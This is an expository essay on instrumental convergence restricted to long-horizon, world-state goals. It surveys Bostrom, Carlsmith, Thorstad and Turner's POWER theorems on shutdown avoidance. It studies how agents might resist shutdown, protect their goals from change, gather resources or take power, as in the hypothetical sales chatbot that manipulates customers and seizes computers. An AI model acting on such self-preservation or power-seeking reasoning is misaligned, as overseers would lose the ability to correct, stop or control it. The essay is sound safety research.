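# Restricting instrumental convergence to long-horizon goals about the state of the world

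## What the restricted claim says and what it answers

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many agents will probably pursue them. An agent here is any system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, and a final goal is whatever the agent values for its own sake. Researchers who worry about advanced AI rely on the claim because it would let them predict some of a system's behavior without knowing its final goals. That behavior includes resisting shutdown and gathering resources, which could bring a capable system into conflict with people.

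The restricted claim is a narrower version of instrumental convergence that covers only agents whose goals concern the state of the world far in the future. For example, an agent that wants a certain river to be clean in fifty years has reason to stay in operation so that it can monitor the factories upstream. It also has reason to seek money and influence over the law, and to stop anyone from changing its goal. The claim doesn't cover an agent that wants its next sentence to be polite, which can write the sentence with what it already has and loses nothing if it is shut down afterward. Any goal can be tested by asking whether another decade of existence or another million dollars would make success more likely. The restricted claim is that the answer is nearly always yes for goals like cleaning the river, and that agents with such goals will tend to act on it.

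### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The idea in its current form goes back to a short conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include improving oneself, guarding one's goals against modification, protecting oneself from harm and acquiring resources. The standard example is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that a robot that is switched off or destroyed plays no more chess, so by the robot's own measure any action that lets this happen is very bad. Omohundro applied the argument to any goal and any design, whether engineers built the system from neural networks or theorem provers.

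The nephew was right about the logic, but the example assumes a time horizon, because "no more chess" is a loss only to a robot that values future games. A robot that wanted only to make the best move in the current position would lose nothing if its owner switched it off a second later.

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the definition that later writers quote. Something is a convergent instrumental value if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values, and he lists five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and people have no such urge to do some things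 that serve their goals, such as filing a tax return.

The definition complements what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If that is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee benign goals, but convergence still helps predict what an AI would have reason to do. For example, an AI whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself.

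In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in the definition that are easy to conflate. The first, about goals, is that certain things would make a wide range of them easier to achieve. The second, about agents, is that they will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank tomorrow even if guaranteed to get away with it. The claim about goals is much easier to establish, but the worry about AI depends on a strong form of the claim about agents.

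### The random-goals objection

One way to make "a wide range" of final goals precise is to count them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, paraphrases the thesis as the claim that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue the thing in question. The randomness represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's final goals, not the way engineers choose them. An observer who knows nothing about those goals has no reason to think that the agent favours one outcome over another, and so treats every permuted variant of a goal (the same values assigned to different outcomes) as equally likely. The power-seeking theorems, the best-known mathematical results in the field, count permuted variants in much this way.

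The random-goals objection is that such counts are weak evidence about trained systems, because training selects goals rather than drawing them at random. Thorstad's example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, and robbing her, which Thorstad values at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it hardly follows that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes put the highest value on a crime, yet a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make anyone more likely to turn criminal. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), borrows Ben Garfinkel's comparison with car parts. Most arrangements of the parts do not make a working car, but this is a poor reason to expect that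 a particular car won't run. Carlsmith adds that developers may be unable to select an AI's goals precisely enough, and regards this as an open empirical question. The objection defeats any direct inference from "most possible goals" to "this system", but it does not show that developers will get the goals they want.

### Two stated conditions and two silent ones

The restricted claim is that instrumental convergence holds for long-horizon goals about the state of the world, rather than for most possible goals. It applies regardless of how an agent acquired its goal. The polite agent and many similar agents are therefore no longer counterexamples. The worry about selection remains in a different form, because someone must now show that training tends to select goals from this class.

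Carlsmith's framework contains the closest published statement of the class. Carlsmith identifies two conditions that an AI's motivations must meet before trying to take over the world could be rational for it, and applies the same analysis to milder conduct such as interfering with shutdown.

One condition is a long enough horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent's goal takes consequences into account. Carlsmith does not set this as a number of years. The agent must have time both to get power and to use it, so the threshold depends on how fast the agent works. In a later essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Extra computing power might help, but breaking into someone's servers to get it could take more than ten minutes. A more capable system might break in within two minutes. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith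 quotes a similar point from an earlier report: short-sighted planners have weaker incentives to grab resources, but how short a horizon must be to be safe depends on what the system can do in that time.

The other condition is that the goal be outcome-directed, meaning that it concerns the state of the world, regardless of which actions brought that state about. Carlsmith calls this "consequentialism", and it requires only that part of the agent's motivation aim at outcomes.

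Either condition can hold without the other. An agent that wants a hot cup of coffee on the desk within five minutes, and does not mind how it gets there, has a goal about the state of the world with a very short horizon. The goal gives it a small reason to stay switched on, as in Stuart Russell's remark, which Tarsney repeats, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. It gives the agent no reason to spend a year building up influence. An agent that wants never to tell a lie, this year or fifty years from now, has a goal that reaches as far ahead as the river agent's. But that goal is about its own conduct, and the agent would still meet it if it were switched off. If the agent instead wanted there to be few lies in the world fifty years from now, influence over everyone else's speech would become useful to it.

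Two further conditions often go unmentioned. One is that the agent never regards its goal as fully achieved. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* says that utility maximisers quickly acquire an interest in controlling everything, but a footnote makes exceptions for agents that are easy to satisfy and agents that care only about the near future. Bostrom thought that easily satisfied goals offer less safety than they appear to. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use spare resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming slightly more confident each time that there are 32. The argument holds only if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about and no other action looks better. An agent that minds using electricity even a little will eventually stop counting. Carlsmith observes that the silliness of a later version, with a single paperclip,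 shows how little Bostrom imagined an agent would have to give up to take over the world.

The remaining condition is that no other value outweighs the goal. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who cares about making one paperclip and about spending the coming week with family. World conquest would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but it would take a month away from home, so the person stays home and makes the paperclip. How strong the competing value has to be depends on what gaining power would require. Carlsmith remarks that most people do not devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The later essay breaks the comparison down into how good the agent considers the best harmless alternative, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how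 much it would mind trying and failing. As in the bank robbery example, an agent can meet both of the stated conditions, and so have some reason to seek power, and still find that it isn't worth it on balance.

The four conditions collect qualifications that Bostrom had already made in passing when he presented the original thesis. His argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future". His strongest statement about cognitive enhancement applies to agents whose goals are "fairly unbounded". In a footnote, he mentions a very high discount rate and final values that require abstention as reasons why even an unrivalled superintelligence might decline to develop some technology. But he also claims in the same paper that convergent goals serve "almost any final goal", which is much broader than these qualifications allow.

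### Utility, reward and policies

Most arguments about convergence use a small set of terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring their actions.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability under the plan. An expected-utility maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility. For example, an agent might assign 1 to a clean river in year fifty and 0 to a dirty one. If lobbying straight away gives a 60 per cent chance of a clean river, and raising money for five years before lobbying gives 75 per cent, the expected utilities are 0.60 and 0.75. The agent therefore raises money first. Raising money is an instrumental goal, meaning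 only that the agent pursues it as a way to get a clean river and doesn't value money for its own sake.

Tarsney stresses that this assumption is about what it is to choose means rationally, and leaves the content of the goals open. It is still a substantial assumption. Omohundro defended it with the example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws. Tarsney is sceptical that arguments of this type show that every well-optimised agent will maximise expected utility. Bostrom also noted that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it expects nobody to exploit them.

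The mathematical results mostly use a simplified world, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, and a rule for which state comes next, possibly with some chance involved. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, however the agent got there. Each state carries a number, its reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that makes the following sum as large as possible (on average, where chance plays a part):

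R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s₀) is the reward of the starting state, R(s₁) that of the state one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, represents the agent's horizon by shrinking the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. If each step is a year, a clean river in year fifty keeps about 61 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.99, about half of one per cent at γ = 0.9, and less than one part in a quadrillion at γ = 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.5 is practically indifferent to the river's distant future, whatever its reward function contains. This version of the model assigns reward to states, so it already assumes a goal about how things are rather than how the agent behaves.

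"Reward" also has two uses that are often confused. In the model, it stands for what the agent is pursuing, while in the training of real systems it is a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust the system. The trained system might pursue that signal, something that was correlated with it during training, or nothing that should be called a goal.

The dispute over the restricted claim comes down to three questions. The first is whether the restriction is legitimate. Some critics think it builds the conclusion into the premise, since a far-reaching goal about the world is more or less by definition one that power would serve. The second is whether convergence is strong within this class of goals. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that rationality favours certain choices even when desires are randomly selected, including choices that leave less to chance. According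 to Tarsney, however, Gallow does not count power-seeking among the genuine cases of convergence. The third is whether trained systems will have such goals at all. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, calls the horizon condition a weak point in the classic arguments. Many of the tasks that people want from AI are over quickly, but others, such as growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, take years.

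## How convergence depends on horizon and on what a goal is about

Defenders of the restricted claim can cite mathematical work on both of its conditions. In a small enough model world, one can calculate exactly what share of goals would lead an agent to keep its options open, and how that share changes when the agent becomes more farsighted or its goal is about something different. Alexander Turner did most of this work, beginning as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. It grew out of a dispute about anthropomorphism. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador had argued in 2019 that AI never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replied in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that an agent needs no instinct to seek power, because the tendency arises from the structure of its environment.

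### Candy now or a choice later

Turner's simplest example is an agent with two possible moves. It can take some candy and have it forever, or it can wait one step and then choose a chocolate bar or a hug from a friend, which also lasts forever. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might give each of the four states (candy, waiting, chocolate, hug) an independent random reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The problem is to find how often waiting would be optimal.

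Let c be the reward for candy, w the reward for the waiting state, and M the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. An agent that takes the candy gets c at every step from then on. An agent that waits gets w once and M at every step after that. Discounting both streams, and rescaling them so that the weights add up to 1, gives the two values to compare:

candy: c

waiting: (1 − γ)w + γM

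Because c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is simply that number. The probability that waiting wins is therefore the average value of waiting. The average of w is 1/2, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so

P(waiting is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

Turner and colleagues give an equivalent formula. An agent that ignores everything beyond the next step (γ = 0) is as likely to take the candy as to wait. As γ approaches 1, the probability of waiting rises to 2/3, because the agent's choice then depends only on which of three final states it ends up in, and waiting leads to two of them.

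The paper does not generalise this probability, but the same steps will do it. Suppose the agent must pass through k states in a row, with no choice to make in any of them, before it can pick from n final options. The best final option now has weight γᵏ, and the forced steps share the remaining 1 − γᵏ. The largest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), which gives

P(waiting is optimal) = 1/2 + γᵏ(n/(n + 1) − 1/2).

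With 99 final options behind 100 forced steps, the probability is about 0.50 at γ = 0.9, 0.68 at γ = 0.99, and 0.94 at γ = 0.999. The three cases differ only in how much weight the agent gives to the distant future.

The number k is how long the agent takes to get a better choice by waiting. Carlsmith raised the same consideration with the ten-minute coding task. If the agent with γ = 0.9 could reach the same 99 options in five steps instead of 100, it would wait with probability 0.79 because it is faster, even though its goal is no more farsighted.

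The example also understates what an agent gives up by waiting. The forced steps give as much reward on average as anything else, so even an agent that ignores the future has no reason to avoid them, and the probability never drops below 1/2. In practice, gathering money or influence usually means forgoing some reward in the meantime. If the forced steps gave no reward, the probability would be γᵏ × n/(n + 1). In the 100-step case, that is almost zero at γ = 0.9 but still about 0.90 at γ = 0.999. Short-sighted agents would then avoid the long route to more options, which fits the restricted claim better.

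### Measuring power

To connect such examples with power, Turner and colleagues needed a measure that doesn't depend on any one goal. They define the POWER of a state (they write it in capitals to separate it from the everyday word) as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the discounted sum of rewards that an optimal policy collects from state s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

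In the candy example, with uniform rewards, an agent that has taken the candy has a POWER of 1/2 because it has no choices left. At the waiting state, POWER is 2/3 because the agent can pick the better of two options. At the start, POWER ranges from 2/3 for the most short-sighted agent to 3/4 for the most farsighted, which can pick the best of three final states.

How much power a position gives can therefore depend on the horizon. In Turner's example, two flatmates agree that one will choose where they get ice cream today and the other will choose where they live next year. The first has more power over the short term and the second over the long term. An early version of the paper gives a numerical example, in which one state offers two final options immediately and another offers three after a delay of one step. The three delayed options give more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

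### What the theorems prove

The first version of the paper assumed, like the calculation above, that rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state. The final version drops this assumption and instead counts the variants of a reward function produced by permuting its rewards among states. If candy is the best final state under a reward function, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate produces a variant for which waiting is best, and so does swapping those of candy and the hug. For an agent that cares only about the long run, at least two thirds of the variants therefore favour waiting, whatever the original rewards were. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that at least half of the variants of every reward function favour it.

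Some of their results hold at every discount factor, provided two conditions are met. The futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of the futures open to it after another, meaning that relabelling the states turns each path in the smaller set into a path in the larger one, step for step. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states in question. The action with more futures then leads to more POWER and is optimal for most reward functions.

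Thorstad explains this with an environment from the paper in which an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a room on the left or shut down permanently. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two places or move between them. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can't stay put in one of them. At any discount factor, most reward functions rank going right at least as high as going left, and going left at least as high as shutting down.

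The remaining results need a γ close to 1, or an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the final options matter, meaning the states or cycles of states in which it could remain forever. The paths to these options need not match, and an action that leads to more of them is optimal for most reward functions. The candy example falls under these results because the path through the waiting state has a delay that the path to the candy lacks.

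An early version of the paper applies this to shutdown, using a grid from a standard AI textbook. The grid has eleven states, and the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. If one state represents shutdown and rewards are independent and identically distributed, a sufficiently farsighted agent will avoid shutdown under 10/11 of reward functions. If avoiding shutdown required some action, the agent would take it under the same 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the action was. The fraction gets closer to 1 as the number of final states increases.

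The results for every discount factor give convergence without a long horizon, but they don't necessarily undermine the restricted claim. They establish the direction of the tendency but not its size, since "at least half" can mean exactly half. They also require a step-for-step match between paths, which is hard to meet in the cases that people worry about. For example, an agent that spends a year building up influence follows a very different path from one that gets straight to work, so the match fails. Only the results for farsighted agents cover a sacrifice now for more options later.

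Turner and colleagues also give an example of how convergence can fail at a short horizon. An agent can go up, to a state where it remains forever, or right, through two forced steps to a choice between two final states. With uniform rewards, the formula above gives going right a tiny advantage at γ = 0.12. But if high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² instead of x, going up is more likely to be optimal, even though it leaves the agent no choices. This is because going right yields a blend of several rewards, and a single draw from this distribution beats the average more often than not.

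Turner and colleagues put the probability that going up is optimal at about 91 per cent, and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the figure. That number can't be right, because at γ = 0.12 an agent that goes right places 88 per cent of its weight on the next state, whose reward has the same distribution as the reward for going up, so the odds must be nearly even. Turner's formula gives about 51 per cent, which suggests a misprint. The example still proves their point that the action with more POWER isn't always the one more likely to be optimal, but the exception is much milder than the printed figure implies.

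Another exception in the paper is larger, and it applies even to the most farsighted agents. One action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final options, while another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of them. POWER is 3/4 in the first state and 2/3 in the second. Yet moving to the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because an agent that prefers one of the two shared options does better by moving to the second. Turner and colleagues describe seeking POWER in such cases as a detour. Being able to reach more options is worth nothing to an agent that already knows which one it wants and can reach it without them.

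All of these results concern optimal policies in a finite world that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole world. The theorems also aren't about money or computing power. As Thorstad stresses, the claim that farsighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues extrapolate from the proofs. Tarsney later proved that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks all of an agent's options.

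### Goals about pixels and goals about actions

Turner used an even simpler world to examine how the object of a goal affects convergence. An agent views a square black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies", meaning that its later commands no longer change what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps control to the end. Turner keeps the environment and the possible moves fixed and varies only what the agent's goal assigns value to.

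For an image of two pixels by two, Turner's counts come out as follows.

| What the goal assigns value to | Possible futures after "death" | Possible futures after pixel 2 | Share of permuted variants favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States (average reward) | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4⁴⁹, about 3 × 10²⁹ | all but about 1 in 10²⁹ |
| Action-observation histories | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | half, leaving out ties |

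With state-based reward, the agent stays in its last state forever, so its average reward depends only on the final image. Death leads to one final image and survival, on Turner's count, to all sixteen. (Strictly speaking, an agent that must flip exactly one pixel per step can reach only eight of the sixteen on the fiftieth step. The bound would then be 8/9, which leaves the comparison much as it was.)

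An observation history is the full sequence of images. A goal over such histories can assign different values to two sequences that end in the same image but differ at step 17. Only one sequence can follow the agent's death, whereas a living agent has four possible flips at each of the 49 remaining steps, and each series of flips produces a different sequence. For almost every assignment of values, at least one of those 4⁴⁹ sequences has a higher value than the single sequence that follows death. On a 100-by-100 image, the number of sequences rises to 10¹⁹⁶. The result also holds if flipping pixel 1 merely limits the agent to two pixels from then on. That would leave about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences open, and the set available after flipping pixel 2 would have room for more than 10¹⁸¹ copies of that smaller set.

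The tendency disappears when the goal is about action-observation histories, which also record every command the agent gave. The dead agent's commands have no effect on the image, but they are still recorded, so it has 4⁴⁹ possible histories, as many as the surviving agent. For any goal of this kind that makes pixel 1 the better first move, we can pair each history that begins with pixel 1 with one that begins with pixel 2 and exchange the values within each pair. The best history then begins with pixel 2, and exchanging the values again restores the original goal. Each variant that favours death is therefore matched with exactly one that favours survival, so there are equally many of both.

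Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, had already observed that goals over action-observation histories can make any behavior optimal. For any rule of behavior, a utility function can assign 1 to histories in which every action follows the rule and 0 to the rest. If the rule is to always twitch, a robot that only twitches maximizes its utility. Turner concluded that an agent with a randomly chosen goal of this kind would tend to look much like that robot, and that caring about outcomes creates the incentive to survive.

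This is the best mathematical support for the second condition of the restricted claim, but it is a result about an average. Goals over action-observation histories include some that ignore the actions completely, and for those the incentive to survive is as strong as in the second row of the table, though they are a tiny part of a huge class. The result therefore does not guarantee anything about a particular goal that mentions the agent's conduct.

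In the mathematical results, goals about whole observation histories show far more convergence than goals about states of the world, although the restricted claim is usually worded in terms of states. Turner inferred that it might be far more dangerous to give a powerful planner a random goal over observation histories than to give an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. For example, an agent might want a river to recover in a particular order, with the fish back before the reeds. Its goal concerns more than the river's state in year fifty, and it has just as much need to be around while the recovery happens. In all three rows, convergence appears when an agent that loses control also loses its influence over the things its goal is about. In the example, the agent would lose its influence over the images but not over its own commands.

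### Chess with random evaluations

Computer chess provided a similar experiment well before the debate about AI risk. A traditional chess program looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions, and works backward, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. A program that looked one move ahead played at random, but its play rapidly became stronger as it looked further ahead, even though the numbers contained no information about chess.

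Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, analysed this effect in terms of mobility, the number of legal moves a player has. Suppose one move leaves the program 30 possible continuations and another leaves it 10, each continuation gets a random score, and we ignore the opponent's replies. The highest of the 40 scores will be among the 30 three times out of four, so the program usually picks the move that keeps more continuations open. On the opponent's turn, the search takes the lowest score instead, so it favours positions in which the opponent has few replies. Having many moves while the opponent has few happens to be an advantage in chess, so the program plays for an advantage without having any concept of one.

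In the experiment, convergence grows with the horizon among random goals. The program gives a random number to each endpoint of its search, and each endpoint corresponds to a particular sequence of moves, so in a sense its goals are about actions. Convergence still appears because a chess player who loses mobility has fewer moves available. The swapping argument fails wherever losing control reduces the actions available to the agent, because it depends on the agent keeping its full list of commands, as the dead agent does in the pixel world.

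### What counts as a state

If convergence depends on which futures a goal can tell apart, it also depends on how the modeller describes a state. A commenter called Ofer argued this in a long exchange with Turner on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. If each state in a model world also includes a log of the agent's past actions, and nothing else changes, different sequences of actions always lead to different states. The map of the world then "unrolls" into a tree that branches equally everywhere. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state in the tree has the same POWER, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. Ofer found it absurd that a passive log could make the instrumental convergence thesis stop applying to a world, and took this as a reason not to count all reward functions equally.

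Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. Most goals over the enlarged states lack the tendency because most of them depend on the log's contents. The original goals still exist in the enlarged world as goals that don't depend on the log, and they favour avoiding shutdown exactly as often as before. Turner also thought the log was less ordinary than it sounded, because it is assumed to record the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. A security camera in the same room couldn't do that, and if the camera's record were the only one, the agent would again have the usual reasons to avoid destruction.

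Ofer answered that the physical world might contain such a log anyway. If a world's laws are deterministic and reversible, its complete present state generally reveals the past, including what the agent did. Turner concedes in the write-up of the pixel results that a reversible world the agent observes completely basically corresponds to the third row of the table. This matters less for an agent that sees only part of the world, as any real system does, because its observations don't reveal the whole past and convergence can reappear.

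They also disagreed about a sales chatbot. Ofer imagined one that keeps producing messages whatever happens and whose reward is the money a customer pays. Such a chatbot might do best by writing a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and stops anyone from interfering with the payments. Turner replied that this is one reward function, whereas convergence is a claim about most of them. Since nothing can stop the chatbot from producing text, most reward functions over its possible outputs give it no reason to prefer such messages. Both points can be correct, because Ofer had in mind the goals someone might plausibly give a chatbot, while Turner was counting all the goals one can write down.

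Ofer's remedy was to weight goals by simplicity, on the theory that real systems are more likely to have goals with short descriptions. Turner had a theorem that if one draws reward functions with a preference for short descriptions, the probability of a power-seeking one is at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of one that isn't, where C is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a suitable swap. This guarantee is weak, since with C = 100 the minimum ratio is less than one part in 10³⁰. Turner expected the true probability to be much higher, because many different swaps would work, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Turner also noted that goals about the log can be simple, so a preference for simplicity wouldn't automatically exclude such goals.

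Turner thought that modellers could not describe states however they liked, because a program receives its observations in a definite format, and that format determines which states are distinct. This matters because most reward functions would favour dying in Pac-Man if the death screen counted as an astronomical number of different states. Another commenter objected that Turner's answer only moves the choice to whoever designs the format. Thorstad's Dreamland, an imaginary shutdown with a vast number of trivially different states, relies on the same weakness.

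Turner's answer works for a known program with a known reward function. It is less useful for a system whose goal emerged in training, because the format of the system's input doesn't determine which differences matter to its goal. A language model's input includes its own earlier words, which are a kind of action log, but this doesn't show whether its goal depends on that log. Leaving the log out of the state has the same mathematical effect as assuming that the agent's goal concerns outcomes and not its own actions. Because the theorems start from that assumption, they can't provide evidence for it.

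### Turner's later verdict

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the pixel-flipping results, calling them correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the work treats a training signal as the agent's goal, which mixes up two uses of "reward", and that real policies are not optimal. In 2024, Turner also withdrew support for the write-up that introduced the counting of permuted variants, judging its technical explanations correct but its speculation wrong. A 2026 argument about AI psychology extends the criticism.

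Turner proved most of the theorems, so these are serious admissions, but they affect some uses of the results more than others. If "reward" means whatever the agent is actually pursuing, the calculations still describe how a farsighted agent with an outcome-directed goal would choose, provided it chooses well. Turner now rejects the inference from "most reward functions" to a prediction about trained networks, but the restricted claim doesn't need that inference.

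In a note, Turner recommends a follow-up paper as more realistic. In that paper, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal and consider decision-makers that range from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience. They find that many of these are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another, and that this is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. The result is still based on counting possible settings, so it is open to the random-goals objection, as the earlier theorems are.

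## The defence: these are the goals that would make an AI dangerous

Turner and Ofer disagreed about how to count goals. A defender of the restricted claim can skip the counting and ask what an AI would have to want before it tried to take power from people. The argument then has four steps:

1. Instrumental convergence is strong for long-horizon, outcome-directed goals.
2. An AI that tried to take power over people and keep it would almost certainly be acting on such a goal.
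3. So other goals, however many there are, are not counterexamples to the worry about AI.
4. The worry needs only that some capable system has a long-horizon, outcome-directed goal.

A critic could list many goals like the polite agent's without weakening this argument, because nobody feared that agents with such goals would try to bring down a government.

### Who argues this way

Carlsmith comes closest to making the whole argument, in two stages. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties. First, they outperform the best people at tasks that bring power today, such as hacking or military strategy. Second, they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Third, that model is good enough to predict what would happen if they got more computing power or stopped people from turning them off. AlphaGo,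 which beat the best human players of the board game Go, has the second property but lacks the third, because its model covers only the board.

If a system with all three properties plans toward an objective its designers got wrong, Carlsmith expects it by default to seek power they never meant it to have, because it can work out that the power would help. He called planners with long-term objectives the "most paradigmatically dangerous", but did not limit the claim to them. In the later essay, he wrote that his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too amorphous, and added the conditions on horizon and outcomes. He calls agents that meet these conditions, and that can also plan and follow through, "the dangerous type". He expects that AI systems outside this type could still do a lot of useful work.

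Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, narrow the claim by choosing which goals to study. They define a system's goals as the outcomes it consistently chooses its behavior to bring about, so every goal is outcome-directed. They then focus on "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They set aside errands like fetching coffee, which make survival useful only briefly. Their category is somewhat wider than the long-horizon goals in the restricted claim, because it also includes large-scale goals that can be completed within a day.

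Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the dangerous means are useful for "almost any goal", much as nearly every driver has to stop for fuel. They don't limit this claim to long-horizon goals. But their argument relies heavily on the superintelligence having open-ended preferences that no amount of resources would fully satisfy. They imagine it caring about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things". Such an AI would belong to the restricted class if even one of those things concerned the distant future, though the others might outweigh it. The chance that at least one does depends on whether the preferences vary independently, because a single training process might give all of them a short horizon.

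Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prefer a week-long plan to a century-long one, because less can go wrong in a week. So even an agent that cares about the next thousand years may have good reason to act this month, especially if it expects someone to build a rival.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has read them differently, as expecting advanced AI to care purely about the state of the world in the long-term future. He inferred this from their writings and did not ask them. One of his reasons was Yudkowsky's argument that an agent with inconsistent preferences will visibly defeat its own purposes. Because goals about actions can make any behavior optimal, as Shah had pointed out, Byrnes thought Yudkowsky must be assuming preferences about future states. Commenters objected that MIRI's technical work doesn't fit this reading. A paper on corrigibility (an AI's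 willingness to let people correct it), co-written by Soares and Yudkowsky, defines utility over the agent's actions as well as what it observes. Byrnes was not persuaded, but added a note to his post saying he might have misread Yudkowsky.

The four-step argument doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it requires only that an AI care partly about the distant future. The dispute matters more for proposals like Byrnes's, which would have an AI care about other things too.

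### A cost to being stopped

The formal results support step 1, but only on average across many goals. Tarsney found "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought it might not predict much.

Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and plans shrewdly to supply only one of two towns, but never considers seizing control. Carlsmith suspects it would be hard to train a system to have this blind spot. The system would have to understand what control could do for its objective and still overlook it every time.

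Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment, in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek, as early evidence that AI systems can discover useful means to their goals. The researchers rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of nearby blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock them in place. But the simulation was simple and it's unclear how much the agents planned, so it is weak evidence about long horizons.

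Another version of step 1 doesn't count goals at all. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers any goal that an agent can achieve only by staying in operation for some length of time with its objective unchanged. If people shut the agent down or change its objective before then, the goal suffers. This follows from what the goal requires, so it makes no difference how common such goals are. Clark writes the expected degree of success as

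X* − vL

where X* is how well the agent would expect to do if nobody ever intervened, v is the probability that someone does, and L is the average loss when that happens. If L is positive, and nothing else changes, a lower v is always better for the goal.

Suppose the river agent has an 80 per cent chance of success if it can work for fifty years, and achieves nothing if anyone shuts it down first. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting the fifty years, so its chance of success falls from 80 per cent to 48. An agent with a ten-minute coding task also risks being shut down before it finishes, but at the same yearly rate the chance is about one in five million. Clark's reasoning applies equally to both agents, since it requires only that a task take some time. But the horizon determines whether the risk is large enough to matter, so the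 restricted claim still needs its condition on the horizon.

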